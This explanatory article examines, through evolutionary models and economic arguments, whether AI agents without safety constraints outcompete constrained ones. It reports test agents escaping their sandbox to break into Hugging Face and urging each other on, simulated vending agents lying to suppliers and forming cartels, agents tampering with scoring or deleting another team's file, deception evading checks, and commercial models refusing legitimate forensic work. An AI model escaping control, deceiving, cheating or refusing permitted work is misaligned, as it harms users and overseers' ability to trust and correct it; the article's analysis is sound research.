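# Do AI agents without safety constraints outcompete constrained ones in a mixed population?

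## What it means for one kind of AI agent to be fitter than another

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps, which may include running code, searching the web, sending email or spending money. Developers train most of these models to refuse certain requests and stay within their permissions, and the companies that deploy agents add their own rules and monitors. A constrained agent declines some profitable actions, or accepts some disadvantage, because of such rules. A constraint-free agent follows no such rules, whatever its goals. A mixed population contains both kinds of agent, which deal with one another and compete for the same users, money and computing power.

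Some researchers expect agents without safety constraints to outcompete constrained ones and take over a mixed population. Others expect customers, rivals and the law to keep unconstrained agents rare. Much of the disagreement depends on terms borrowed from biology, especially fitness, which here means the rate at which a variant gains copies, users or resources in a given environment.

### Lacking constraints and having the wrong goals

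An unconstrained AI agent will refuse to do very little. A misaligned agent pursues goals that the people responsible for it would reject. Discussions of dangerous AI often conflate these traits, but an agent can have either one without the other. A single incident in July 2026 produced examples of both traits.

During OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability, agents escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. Hugging Face's engineers then tried to use commercial language models to analyze the attack's more than 17,000 logged events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), these models blocked the requests because the providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack code from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's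 Opus and Fable. The engineers instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. GLM-5.2 was less constrained for this job than the commercial models, and it did what its operators asked.

The attacking agents were misaligned, in that they had left their assigned tasks and nobody at OpenAI wanted them on Hugging Face's servers. Yet OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that some of them still followed some rules. One agent proposed writing to a dataset's owner to ask for access, and presented this to the others as an ethical concern. The proposal was rejected as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system.

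People adopt models without safety training, but this doesn't show whether they would adopt misaligned agents. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models on Hugging Face from which somebody had removed the safety training, and 8,164 repackaged copies. Of 1,643 applications built to work with such models, it classified 25% as explicitly malicious, while the rest could serve legitimate or harmful ends. But even a fraud tool is not a misaligned agent if it does what the fraudster wants, because the bad goal belongs to its operator.

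### When selection applies

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals in a population differ (variation), later individuals resemble the earlier ones they derive from (inheritance), and some variants leave more successors than others (unequal reproduction). None of these conditions refers to DNA, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) uses them as the first step of an argument about AI. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, disputes that argument and points out that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. Its essay version nevertheless grants that present AI systems meet all three conditions.

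Some of the best measurements come from Hugging Face, where many models are labeled with the model they derive from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these labels to draw family trees across 1.86 million models. Models in the same family resembled one another more than random pairs did. Some models had far more descendants than others. In one family of 147, IBM's original model had eighteen direct descendants, and only two of those had descendants of their own. Unlike in biology, two models adapted from the same parent resembled each other more, on average, than they resembled the parent. Changes therefore come fast and in a common direction, perhaps because many developers adapt models for the same market.

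Laufer and colleagues compared descriptions of models (licence, language, task), not their behaviour, so their family trees are weak evidence that safety constraints pass from a parent model to its offspring. On behaviour, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, including its vulnerability to attack.

What counts as an individual also matters. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models and their lineages as the units of selection, and compares the adjustments within a single training run to the development of one organism. For agents, the unit can be smaller than a model, because the same model may behave as two variants when given different instructions and tools.

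### How a variant multiplies

An AI variant can spread in several ways, and it may do well in one and badly in another. The simplest is that users choose it. Software is easy to copy, so a variant can spread about as fast as people switch to it, as Hugging Face's engineers did with GLM-5.2. A variant can also spread through operators, since a company that finds an agent profitable runs more instances of it. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, similarly defines fitness as the amount of computing resource that humans allocate to a program's descendants.

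Developers multiply a variant when they build successors from it, whether by training it further for a narrower job, training a new model on its outputs, or merging it with another model by averaging their parameters. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, treats the results as generations and compares these practices with asexual and sexual reproduction. Unlike an animal, a successor can inherit what its predecessor learned, which *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) classes as Lamarckian evolution. Developers also cannot recall a model once they have released it. 10a Labs found that others repackaged each model without safety training 2.4 times on average, and these copies stay in circulation after the original is deleted.

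An agent might also copy itself. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes small models that copy themselves with variations that the copies inherit, which meets two of Lewontin's conditions. The first version copied itself too well for selection to improve it, so the researchers deliberately built a poor replicator and let it evolve in a population.

Finally, an agent's text and ideas can spread even when the agent itself does not. During the July incident, agents that were supposed to work separately improvised a message board, and OpenAI found that they adopted goals from one another there. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on. Agents also spread the false claim that the scoring system would reject an answer obtained by cheating, and many kept attacking Hugging Face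 although they had held the answer for days.

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) finds no suggestion in the official reports that these agents made full copies of themselves, and interprets the episode as the spread of memes, Richard Dawkins's term for ideas that replicate as genes do. A misaligned goal can gain followers this way while the number of agents stays the same. It can also fail to gain them, as it did with some agents who read the board, judged the activity unethical and left.

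### The arithmetic of growth

Suppose that constraint-free agents make up a share x of the population. Let f be their fitness, here the number of successors that each leaves per round of copying, and let g be the fitness of constrained agents. The average fitness is

f̄ = x · f + (1 − x) · g

and the share in the next round is

x′ = x · f / f̄

This is the round-by-round form of the replicator equation. A variant's share x grows when its fitness f is above the population's average f̄ and shrinks when it is below. Chassang uses the continuous version, dx/dt = x · (f − f̄) / f̄, for a model economy in which agents trade crops to make beer, send some beer to humans and invest the rest in expansion. An agent that gives away half its beer has half the fitness of one that gives away none and trades equally often.

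With only two variants, each round multiplies the ratio of constraint-free to constrained agents by f/g. If constraint-free agents are 5% fitter, that factor is 1.05, and the selection coefficient (the proportional difference in fitness) is 0.05. If they start at 1% of the population, the ratio is 1 to 99, so it must grow 99-fold for them to reach half. That takes ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 rounds.

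| Rounds | Share if 5% fitter | Share if 5% less fit | Share if 5% less fit, while 0.1% of constrained agents lose their constraints each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| 50 | 10% | 0.08% | 1.9% |
| 94 | 50% | 0.008% | 2.0% |
| 188 | 99% | below 0.0001% | 2.0% |

The growth of an initially rare type is easy to overlook, because more than half of the 94 rounds pass before its share rises much above a tenth. How long a round lasts depends on the channel. The 94 rounds would take nearly eight years if each lasted a month, or about three months if each lasted a day.

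The calculation assumes that the advantage stays constant and that successors resemble their predecessors. Harris examines what happens when the resemblance is poor. The Price equation, a more general formula from biology, splits the change in a trait's population average into two terms. One is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, which is the effect of selection. The other is the average difference between offspring and parents. When the second term is large, a very fit variant can lose to a less fit one whose offspring resemble it more closely.

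Harris shows that average fitness need not rise among AI systems that design their own successors. The long-run outcome depends on a "lineage exponent", roughly the growth rate of a program's line of descent averaged over many generations. Fitness does converge on the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of founding a line just like itself. If a constraint-free agent won many customers but retraining gave all its successors constraints, it would have a low lineage exponent despite its high fitness.

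### Why a losing variant can persist

The last column of the table follows a variant that loses ground to its competitors in every round and still doubles its share. It persists because new cases keep arising. Let q be its share, s its disadvantage and u the rate at which constrained agents turn into constraint-free ones. In each round selection removes a share of about s · q, while conversion adds about u. The two cancel when

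q = u / s

If constrained agents become unconstrained at a rate u of 0.1%, and unconstrained agents have a fitness disadvantage s of 5%, the unconstrained share settles at 2%. Biologists call this mutation–selection balance. In a population of a million, 2% is 20,000 agents, so a variant can be numerous even if its share isn't growing. Halving u or doubling s halves the share. If u is at least as large as s, there is no balance, and constrained agents disappear even though they are fitter, because they convert faster than their advantage can replace them.

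For AI agents, u is clearly above zero. Some people deliberately remove models' safety training. 10a Labs counted about 89 new models a month published with it removed before a tool that automates the removal appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. Misaligned conduct can also arise unintentionally. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model behind the July incident. Neither finding gives a value for u, which would require knowing how many constrained agents were in use and how many of them changed.

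A variant can also hold a steady minority share because its advantage shrinks as it spreads. The first agents willing to do some forbidden job may find many customers, but later ones have to split the same demand. The variant is then fitter than average while it is rare, and its share stops growing when the advantage reaches zero.

### Takeover, stable minority or extinction

A constraint-free or misaligned variant that starts out rare can take over, persist as a stable minority or go extinct. In a takeover, its share of the population approaches 100%. A stable minority's share settles at, or fluctuates around, some lower level. Extinction means the variant disappears and does not return, which requires both that existing cases lose out and that new ones stop arising. Harris similarly divides the outcomes for traits of AI programs into takeover, survival and extinction. In a small population,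 chance can also make a rare variant die out despite an advantage or, less often, take over despite a disadvantage.

An agent's fitness depends on its environment. Hosted models lost Hugging Face's forensic work because of their filters, but the same filters might win them a contract with a bank that fears misuse. Hugging Face itself said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. The environment also affects how agents behave. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT product.

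*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, divides environments by who controls reproduction. In "breeder" scenarios, humans set the criteria and decide what to copy, so they can reduce a variant's fitness to zero by not running it. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from the open environment. Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thinks *Evolvable AI* overstates how close it is. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) invokes the precautionary principle, arguing that uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective prevention. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) objects that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. Real cases can mix the two scenarios. In July 2026, OpenAI's staff decided which agents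 to run but had no control over which ideas spread among them.

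## The argument that selection favours agents without constraints

Lewontin's three conditions imply that selection will act on AI agents, but they do not determine which agents it will favour. Hendrycks argues that it will favour selfish ones. He defines selfish behaviour as anything that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. An AI system that puts people out of work can count as selfish even if it has no concept of a human. The definition therefore includes some agents that are misaligned and some that do exactly what their owners ask.

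### From competition to selfish agents

The argument starts from competition. A company that lets AI agents do more of its work with fewer checks can undercut one that doesn't, and armies face the same pressure in a harsher form. Hendrycks imagines commanders who believe there is a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons, but a 100% chance of losing the war if only the enemy uses them. Those commanders might rationally use the weapons anyway.

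Agents will also vary, because companies adapt them to different jobs and set them different limits. One company may tell its agents never to break the law, while a less responsible one may tell them to avoid getting caught breaking it.

The next premise is that humans have only weak control over which agents spread. People check an agent's work carefully at first, then stop after months without errors. They also judge agents by results, so an agent that succeeds by forbidden means looks good until somebody discovers how it succeeded. Hendrycks compares this with Volkswagen, which installed software that cut its cars' emissions only during official tests so that they would pass.

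Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will be selfish even if some developers build safe ones, because other developers will build less scrupulous agents that outcompete them. Making the safe agents safer does not address this problem, because the conclusion is about what share of a mixed population each kind of agent will hold. Hendrycks says that unprecedented global coordination could suppress the competition itself.

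As historical evidence for these premises, Hendrycks notes that AI has become less transparent as it has improved. People could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, but nobody fully understands how modern neural networks reach their answers. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but much weaker evidence that customers will accept agents that break rules.

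### More options can't hurt, or can they?

One step in the argument seems to need no facts about companies or armies. Hendrycks expects agents with weaker constraints to outperform others "because they have more options". An agent that can break the law may seldom do so, but when a crime would benefit it and go unnoticed, it gains something a law-abiding agent does not. The rest of the time, it can do whatever the law-abiding agent does.

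Let A be the set of actions open to a constrained agent and B the set open to a constraint-free one, so that B contains everything in A and more. If each action a brings a payoff u(a), then

max u(a) over B ≥ max u(a) over A

This inequality holds whatever the payoffs are, which makes it the strongest step in the argument. However, it shows only that the constraint-free agent can do at least as well as the constrained one. The size of its advantage depends on how often a forbidden action would increase its payoff, and by how much. Suppose such an opportunity comes up in one job per thousand and doubles the payoff from that job. The advantage is then 0.1%, and constraint-free agents that start at 1% of the population need about 4,600 rounds to reach half, compared with 94 rounds at an advantage of 5%.

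The inequality also requires the agent to choose well from the larger set. If the same agent misjudges one other job per thousand and pays a fine worth two jobs, it does worse than the constrained agent. Real agents make this kind of mistake, as OpenAI's did when they prolonged their attack on Hugging Face for no gain.

The argument's most important assumption is that the payoff, written u(a), depends only on the action. In a population, it also depends on how customers, suppliers and other agents treat the agent, and they may treat it differently because of what it is able to do, even if it has not done it. Suppose an honest job pays 10 and a job that includes some unnoticed cheating pays 12. If customers cannot tell the two kinds of agent apart, the constraint-free agent earns 12 for every 10 the constrained agent earns. If they can, and 30% of its customers go elsewhere, it earns only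 8.4 for every 10. Behaving honestly won't bring those customers back, because they left over what the agent might do. In such a market, having fewer options is an advantage because the constraint is a commitment that attracts partners.

The option-set argument is also more about an agent's rules than its goals. A commenter called EJT made this point under *AI and Evolution* (Dan H, 2023), Hendrycks's summary of the paper on a web forum. EJT compared the constraint-free agent to David Hume's "sensible knave", who is honest except when dishonesty pays, and granted that extra options could help it. But an agent that cares about human welfare can also do without fixed rules of honesty and deceive when that serves people, which gives it the same options as the knave. So even if the argument succeeds, it shows that selection favours constraint-free agents over constrained ones, not misaligned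 agents over aligned ones.

Inferring that agents without rules will have bad goals requires another premise, such as that competition favours whichever values maximise growth. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined this worry. EJT thought people would preserve and copy AIs that appear to care about them, so caring, or imitating it convincingly, would be an advantage. EJT also suggested that group selection could favour altruistic agents, because those that could read one another's source code might form groups that exclude selfish ones.

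### Machines that copy themselves first

The argument makes an unstated assumption about how well buyers can tell one AI from another. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) vary this assumption in an economic model, where buyers can tell AIs apart perfectly, imperfectly or not at all.

The economy runs on hardware and a fixed supply of electricity. A machine is one unit of hardware running AI software, and each firm runs one machine. The firm decides how much electricity the machine gets, so humans can always unplug it, but the software determines what the machine makes. A machine of type h first makes h copies of itself, including the software, and then uses any remaining electricity to make goods for people. Each round of production uses up the machines. The ideal type is therefore h = 1, which replaces itself once and uses the rest of its electricity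 to make goods for people. Then an error in copying the software creates a few machines with h slightly above 1.

If buyers can identify the software exactly, the market can price every machine with h above 1 at zero. A firm that owns one cannot sell its copies, so it leaves the machine switched off and the type dies out. Transparency does not guarantee this outcome, because it protects a population only if others act on what they know. In the same model, all types can also sell at one price, and then machines with h above 1 spread even though everyone could identify them. Chassang also makes every agent's type visible, and simple altruists, who trade with anyone, still disappear from the simulation.

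If buyers cannot distinguish the machines at all, every machine gets the same price and the same amount of electricity. Those with h above 1 make more copies of themselves and displace the rest. They multiply until each machine's share of the electricity is only enough to make one copy of itself, which leaves none for consumer goods. A slight fault in the software can therefore reduce human consumption to zero.

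The main result is for the case in between, where buyers can measure only imperfectly how many copies a machine makes. Ely and Szentes prove that with any imperfect measurement, however accurate, the only stable outcome is the one with no consumer goods.

Suppose, for example, that the measurement of how many copies a machine makes can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, with small errors more likely than large ones (a triangular distribution). An ideal machine makes one copy, so its measurement never exceeds 1.1, and buyers refuse the copies of any machine whose measurement does.

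| Copies each machine makes | Share of copies that buyers refuse | Copies that buyers accept, per machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 1.001 | 0.005% | 1.00095 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.92 |

Machines gain ground when they make 1% too many copies but lose it when they make 5% too many. Reducing the excess tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, reduces the share refused a hundredfold, so a small enough excess is always an advantage. More accurate measurement only changes how small it must be.

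However, the theorem describes where the process ends, not how long it takes. In the example, the fastest-growing type makes about 1% too many copies and would need about 930 rounds to go from 1% of the population to half. If the errors were ten times smaller, it would need about 92,000. Imperfect monitoring could therefore delay a takeover long enough for people to find and fix the fault.

In the model, humans cannot modify the software, so such repairs are impossible. Each machine is also judged on a single measurement, whereas real buyers can pool the records of thousands of identical copies. Finally, the model's machines build their own successors, while today's agents depend mostly on developers and users to reproduce. The main reply to Hendrycks is based on this dependence.

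### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich argue that AI evolves more like farm animals than like wild ones. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" according to features such as how faithfully they copy and whether success depends on an individual's own traits. In a typical Darwinian population, offspring inherit only from their parents, and change comes in small, undirected steps. AI developers, by contrast, borrow ideas from rival lines of models and sometimes replace a whole design at once. Above all, they can foresee some of the effects of a change and choose variants for a purpose. Boudry and Friederich argue that the more foresight directs the process, the less reason there is to expect selfishness, because developers, like animal breeders, can select for docility and obedience.

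Dogs are the usual example. An article from Human Progress points out that dogs that attack people are usually killed or at least kept from breeding, although breeders of some lines have selected for aggression towards other animals. The article defines domestication as human control over reproduction, so it counts house cats as only partly domesticated. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs would be a grave danger if they "went feral" and escaped such control.

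Müller and colleagues think the comparison with livestock is falsely reassuring. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research), they argue that farmers bred animals for traits that had no effect on whether people could control them, while AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive people and escape. They add that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects for the ability to evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They therefore want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete".

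Boudry replied in May 2026 in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* and at greater length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. He notes that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. The example shows that a system can be very able without having a drive to dominate. But a chess program can only move pieces, while an agent with network access can use greater ability to get past the limits on its task, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

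The two sides also disagree about the effect of spreading control among many people. Müller and colleagues argue that when hobbyists, companies and criminals can all copy and modify open-weight models, the result is more like an ecology than a farm. Boudry answers that medieval crops and dogs had no central breeding programme either. Boudry argues that many breeders with different tastes should produce many kinds of AI, so all lines are less likely to become selfish. If some users choose models for their ability to attack or evade filters, Boudry attributes the harm to those users' intentions rather than to blind evolution.

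This answer gives a good reason to doubt that selection will soon produce agents with selfish drives, but it doesn't count against the spread of agents without constraints. A fraudster who picks an agent because it refuses nothing increases that variant's share of the population, whether or not the choice counts as domestication.

In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues object that breeders of complex AI can judge only its outward behaviour, and that behavioural tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that there is some risk, but points out that people bred dogs for millennia without knowing any genetics. He also denies that present models deceive in the biological sense, since whether a deployed model deceives anyone has no effect on its future copies.

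That last claim seems too strong. Developers and users decide which models to keep partly on how well they appear to behave, so deceiving them could affect how many copies a model gets. Boudry argues more convincingly elsewhere that AI companies retrain models when they find deception, which puts deceptive models at a disadvantage. But retraining removes only the deception that someone finds. Selection could therefore work against clumsy deception and favour the kind that passes tests, much as buyers in the example above eliminate machines that make 5% too many copies but miss those that make 1% too many.

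The two sides are closer on policy than their titles suggest. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but expects some to get loose eventually, by accident or on purpose. He predicts an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which well-behaved AIs hunt down the feral ones and neither side wins permanently. Feral agents would then persist as a minority.

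### Breeders who have to compete

Hendrycks anticipated the domestication reply in an appendix. Humans do choose which AI systems to develop, but under pressure they select whatever keeps them competitive. A developer who breeds out selfish traits may end up with a less fit agent while another developer keeps building fitter, selfish ones. Hendrycks therefore sees little use in separating artificial from natural selection, and on this view "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". Humans may also act too late, because they cannot easily withdraw an agent once they depend on it. Hendrycks adds that anyone dismissing natural selection as negligible would have to show that it is weak, with slow adaptation, few distinct agents and little competition.

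This is a strong answer to anyone who thinks human choice is enough to keep AI safe, but it supports Hendrycks's conclusion only where safety and competitiveness conflict. If customers want agents that stay within their permissions, companies competing for those customers will select for restraint. Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that AI companies are racing towards better alignment and that their models have scored better on alignment tests over time. Rising scores are evidence against Hendrycks's prediction, though weaker evidence than they would be if the tests caught all misconduct.

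Whether breeders favour constrained agents therefore depends on what buyers reward and what they can detect, neither of which follows from the logic of selection.

### What would test the premises

The option-set inequality is mathematics, but almost everything else in the argument is an empirical claim. The first claim to check is that models inherit a lack of constraints. Researchers could take parent and offspring models from family trees such as those of Laufer and colleagues, test them with the same forbidden requests, and measure how often the trait survives retraining.

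If the premise of weak oversight is right, companies will drop checks as their agents build up a clean record, and companies with fewer checks will gain market share. Staffing, incident and sales records could confirm or refute both predictions.

Researchers could measure the competitive advantage by giving one model two sets of instructions, one with constraints and one without, and letting both versions compete for the same jobs. Counting each version's customers and earnings, after fines and lost contracts, would give a selection coefficient for that market. Experiments can also let the instructions evolve. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, an October 2026 experiment, evolved agents' prompts using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and published the evolved prompts and transcripts.

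The same design could test the hidden premise by telling only half of the customers which version they were dealing with. If the constraint-free version won only among the uninformed customers, its advantage would come from concealment rather than from the extra options themselves. Varying how flagrantly the agents break rules would test the mechanism in Ely and Szentes's model, which implies that slight violations should spread where large ones fail.

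It is harder to measure whether agents are escaping human breeding. Rana and Singh propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing checks, which would examine the whole system around a model as well as the model's abilities and biases. Even a good assessment might not supply the numbers theorists need. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models aligned and self-directed behaviour as inherited probabilities. It defines alignment by what AI systems do and how this affects their reproduction, so it needs no assumptions about their inner goals. But several of its parameters are hard to estimate, including the systematic risk from shocks that hit all members of a lineage at once.

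## What different safety constraints cost an agent

An agent with more options can do at least as well as one with fewer, but how much better it can do depends on which options a constraint removes. For example, a rule against breaking into computers and a rule that sends half of all profits to charity affect fitness very differently. The table sorts the common kinds of constraint by what the agent gives up.

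| Constraint | What the agent gives up | When this lowers its fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers to humans | Money, goods or computing power it could have used to expand | Always |
| Refusals | Certain jobs | When the job pays and a rival will do it |
| Human approval and monitoring | Time and computing power | When customers care more about speed and price than about checks |
| Bans on fraud and theft | Gains at the expense of others | When detection is weak |
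| Honesty and reliability | Shortcuts that deceive its own customer | Seldom, if customers can tell good work from bad |

Transfers are the simplest case. If agents reinvest everything they keep, one that gives away 2% of its income multiplies by a factor 2% smaller each round than one that gives away nothing. Constraint-free agents would then need about 227 rounds to go from 1% of the population to half. But today's agents seldom own anything. They hand their output to an operator who decides whether to run more copies of them, so the handover is closer to a sale than a gift. True transfers will matter more if agents come to hold money and buy their own computing power.

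### The side effects of safety training

A developer can write a constraint into an agent's instructions or train it into the underlying model. Training changes the model's parameters, which can make the model worse at unrelated tasks. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax or safety tax. For reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in performance on reasoning tasks after safety training, or zero if performance doesn't drop.

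Early studies differed on whether training on human feedback makes models less capable. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, recounts that it made OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, worse at some public language tests. Mixing in some of the original kind of training greatly reduced this decline. Another group found that training on human feedback weakened models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but improved models with 13 and 52 billion.

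More recent results also vary by model. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) raised the strength of alignment from 0 to 2 in two small open-weight models and tested them before and after. On school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 82.2% to 65.5%, while Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 57.0% to 54.7%. Both improved by five and seven points on a test of common misconceptions. A customer who wanted only mathematics would have received 20% fewer correct answers from Qwen and 4% fewer from Llama. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

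Some of the safety tax comes from the training method, and developers can reduce it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several ways, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning or using safety examples with shorter chains of reasoning. It also cites evidence that training a model to reason can severely weaken its safety. A developer who improves a constrained agent's reasoning may therefore loosen its constraints by accident.

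*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to a model's ordinary training data and finds only a marginal effect on general ability. It notes that developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques that are cheap and easy to fit into existing training. Competition therefore selects among constraints as well as among agents. If developers reject the constraints that reduce ability most, measurements on released models will show a small loss partly for that reason, and will understate how much stricter constraints would reduce ability.

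Whether the tax grows as models do is less clear. Canale models the effort needed to hold a risk at a fixed level as

B(N) = a · N^α

where N is the size of the model. If α is below 1, the effort takes up a shrinking share of a budget that grows in proportion to N. In tests on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the exponent was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting stated risky dispositions. At 0.48, a model ten times as large needs about three times as much corrective computing. The result for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was inconclusive. The exponents for false answers and risky dispositions also crept towards 1 among the largest models tested, so it would be unwise to extend the trend to frontier systems, and Canale does not.

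### Refused work

An agent that refuses a job loses what the job would have paid, if the job was worth taking. It loses nothing by refusing a customer who never pays, or by refusing a job that no rival will take if the customer then asks for something else. The larger losses probably come from refusing jobs that the safety rule wasn't meant to block.

*The Alignment Veto* (2025) put cultural questions about 16 countries to a range of models. Those trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones. If an agent refused legitimate paid work at the latter rate, and each refusal lost the agent only that job, it would lose about an eighth of its legitimate income. The questions were not paid jobs, so the figure is only a guide to how often models may refuse harmless requests. Larger models did not refuse noticeably more or less. The training method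 mattered more. In two families of models, the gap between refusal rates on sensitive and benign questions widened with each stage, from training on examples to training on preferences to training on rewards that a program can verify.

The same problem led Hugging Face's investigators to switch to GLM-5.2 in July 2026, after Anthropic's models "refused a large part of that work", according to the company's later account, quoted in Fortune. Using language models to analyze the attack log let the investigators finish in hours what would usually have taken days, so a model that refused the work would have slowed them down. Running GLM-5.2 on their own machines also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials within the company.

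The providers may lose more than that one job. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. Companies that follow this advice will turn to the less constrained model first. The attackers had no usage policy to obey, so the filters hindered only the defenders.

This is a clear case of a customer taking work to a less constrained competitor because of a constraint, but it involves one customer with an unusual need, and nobody has published what the lost business was worth. The provider also lost the work more because it couldn't verify who was asking than because of the rule itself. With that verification, providers could keep refusing attackers and lose only the attackers' business.

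### Fraud, honesty and profit

A ban on fraud costs an agent only the frauds that would have paid. Suppose an undetected fraud gains G, a detected one costs L in fines and lost business, and the chance of detection is d. The average value of committing it is

(1 − d) · G − d · L

which is positive only if d is below G / (G + L). If getting caught costs nine times as much as getting away with it gains, the ban is free once victims or authorities detect more than one fraud in ten.

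Detection is weak in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent gets $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00. The competitor matched that price. The lie cut the cost of each soda by about a quarter, a saving that an agent with a strict rule against lying would have missed.

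Yet the models that lied did not earn the most overall.

| Model | Average balance after a year, playing alone | Conduct that Andon Labs observed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games against rivals |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
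| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected cartels about thirty times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

GPT-6 Astra was the most honest model and made the most money, so honesty did not prevent success even where lies went unchecked. Honesty may still have reduced its earnings, because the models differ in other ways and GPT-6 Astra may have been good enough at ordinary business to come first anyway. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, but its refusal to join cartels does not explain the drop, because the balances come from games without rivals, where there was nobody to collude with.

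Cheating on a task is different because the victim is often the agent's own customer. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing boundaries the agent should respect.

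OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models on sale, cheated in 0.8% of runs. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, and the four open-weight models cheated in between 16.6% and 44.1%. These estimates carry considerable uncertainty. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. That range may be too wide to rank the best models against one another, but uncertainty of that size is far too small to explain the fifty-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7.

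Top capability and a low rate of cheating can therefore go together. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted in The Decoder, similarly found that cheating depends substantially on training techniques, "including alignment training, and not just raw capability". One plausible reason the two can go together is that training a model to stop faking results also trains it to produce real ones. The tracker does not show what OpenAI spent to get the rate so low, or whether the model would have been even better without that effort.

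Honesty is rewarded less reliably when the person harmed is not the customer. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The person who asked for the space got it. A buyer who looks only at completed tasks would count this as a success, and an agent that stopped to ask the other team might look slow.

### The price of being checked

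Approval and monitoring take time and computing power even when the agent does nothing wrong. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) checks for cheating in its tests by having a language model review each agent's full sequence of reasoning and actions. A company that monitored its agents this way would have to pay for the review as well as the work. If the review added 15% to its computing bill, a rival using the same model without monitoring could undercut it by up to that amount.

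Prices already differ between models by much more than a 15% surcharge. A year of Vending-Bench cost $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, which earned only about 8% more before fees and less than 3% more after them. Operators choosing between such models are unlikely to base their decision on a 15% surcharge alone, though it could matter between otherwise identical agents.

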